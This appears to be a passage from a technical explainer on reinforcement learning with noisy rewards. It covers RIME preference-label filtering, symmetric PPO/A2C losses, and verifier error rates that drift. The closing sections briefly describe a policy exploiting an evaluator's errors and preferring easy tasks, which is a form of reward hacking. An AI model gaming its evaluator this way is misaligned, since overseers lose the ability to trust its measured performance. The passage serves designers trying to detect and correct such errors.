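When a reward network learns from human preferences, the designer can look for wrong labels before they affect it. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds on PEBBLE and uses the reward network's own predictions to find suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that strongly contradicts the network's prediction is probably wrong.

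RIME measures the contradiction as −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the teacher's choice. It sorts the labels with two thresholds:

1. It keeps a label if −ln p is below a lower threshold. This threshold is more tolerant early in training, when the network is less reliable.
2. It reverses a label if −ln p is above 6.9, which means that the network gave the teacher's choice a probability below 0.001.
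3. It leaves out the labels in between.

The filter depends on a sensible reward network from the start. RIME therefore trains the network during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward, and keeps the policy, critic and reward network when the preference labels arrive.

With 30% of labels wrong, RIME raised the average return on Walker from 431 to 741 and the success rate on Button Press from 22% to 80%. On Walker, the filter alone reached 457 and the early training alone 483, so most of the gain required both. These figures come from five runs with large variation between them.

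Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics training to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' choices disagreed with an expert's reward function, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and did much better than PEBBLE. If the disagreements had all been mistakes, spread evenly across the labels, those 100 labels would have carried about as much information as three correct ones. The students were probably much more reliable on the clear cases, or judged some backflips differently from the expert's reward function without being wrong.

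RIME repairs the labels, so PPO could also learn from the resulting reward network, but all the tests used SAC. Its filter is weaker against consistent mistakes. If a teacher always prefers a certain flaw, the reward network learns that preference, and RIME may discard or reverse the few correct labels that contradict it.

### A symmetric loss for policy gradients

Byun and Perrault (2025), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, leave the reward alone and change the loss of A2C and PPO. They adapt a method from image classification with wrong labels, which adds a second loss with the roles of prediction and label exchanged. In A2C, for an action with a positive advantage, the sum of the two losses multiplies the usual gradient by

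α + βπ(a|s)

where α and β are constants. The policy therefore responds relatively less to a high score for an unlikely action, and more to one for an action it already favours.

With 10% of rewards flipped, symmetric PPO beat ordinary PPO in 19 of 22 Atari games. It also did better in 16 of 22 games without added noise, so part of the benefit does not depend on faulty rewards. Symmetric A2C improved only marginally on ordinary A2C. Byun and Perrault attribute the difference between PPO and A2C to noise that PPO introduces by normalising advantages within small batches, which reversed the sign of more than 5% of advantages in many Atari games.

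Another possible explanation is that Symmetric PPO benefits from larger updates or weaker clipping. For positive advantages, the term it adds to PPO equals PPO's own objective without clipping, apart from a constant.

The flips also added false rewards on ordinary frames, which favours longer games. This may be why PPO's score on Centipede rose from 2,961 to 4,759 with the noise. A symmetric loss does not remove such an offset in the reward. Q-learning has no policy loss to change, so it has no direct equivalent of this method.

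### Error rates that vary or drift

Every correction based on flip rates assumes that the rates from the calibration data still hold during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose half the prompts come from each group, there are no false positives, and the designer corrects the reward using the average rejection rate of 24.8%. A correct answer then earns 1.32 on average for an easy problem and 0.68 for a hard one, instead of 1 for both.

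GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so this would mainly slow learning on hard problems. But an agent that can choose its tasks would learn to prefer the easy ones, whether it was trained with a policy-gradient or a value-based method.

Separate error rates for each type of input would help. Wang and colleagues extend their theory to a separate confusion matrix for each state, and the sample bound then depends on the state whose matrix has the smallest determinant. Each type of input also needs its own calibration labels. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, and error rates of 40% in both directions, J is 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.07. Dividing by such an uncertain estimate can make the corrected rewards much too large or too small.

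Error rates can also change as the policy improves. The same verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from stronger models. Suppose it also rejects 10% of right answers from every model, and the designer calibrated the reward correction on the weak model. For the stronger models, the corrected reward would average 1 for a right answer and 0.88 for a wrong one. Even after recalibration, J (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) would be only 0.07, and learning would need roughly 200 times as many samples as with a perfect verifier.

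Wang and colleagues' algorithm tracked changing flip rates in a small test by keeping only recent rewards. This worked because the errors were random, so the most common reward for each action was still the true one. If a policy has learned to exploit an error in the evaluator, it gets the wrong reward every time, so the designer cannot detect the error from recent rewards and needs new true labels for the current policy's behaviour. Even then, dividing by J cannot lower the exploit's reward relative to that of a correct answer the evaluator also accepts.
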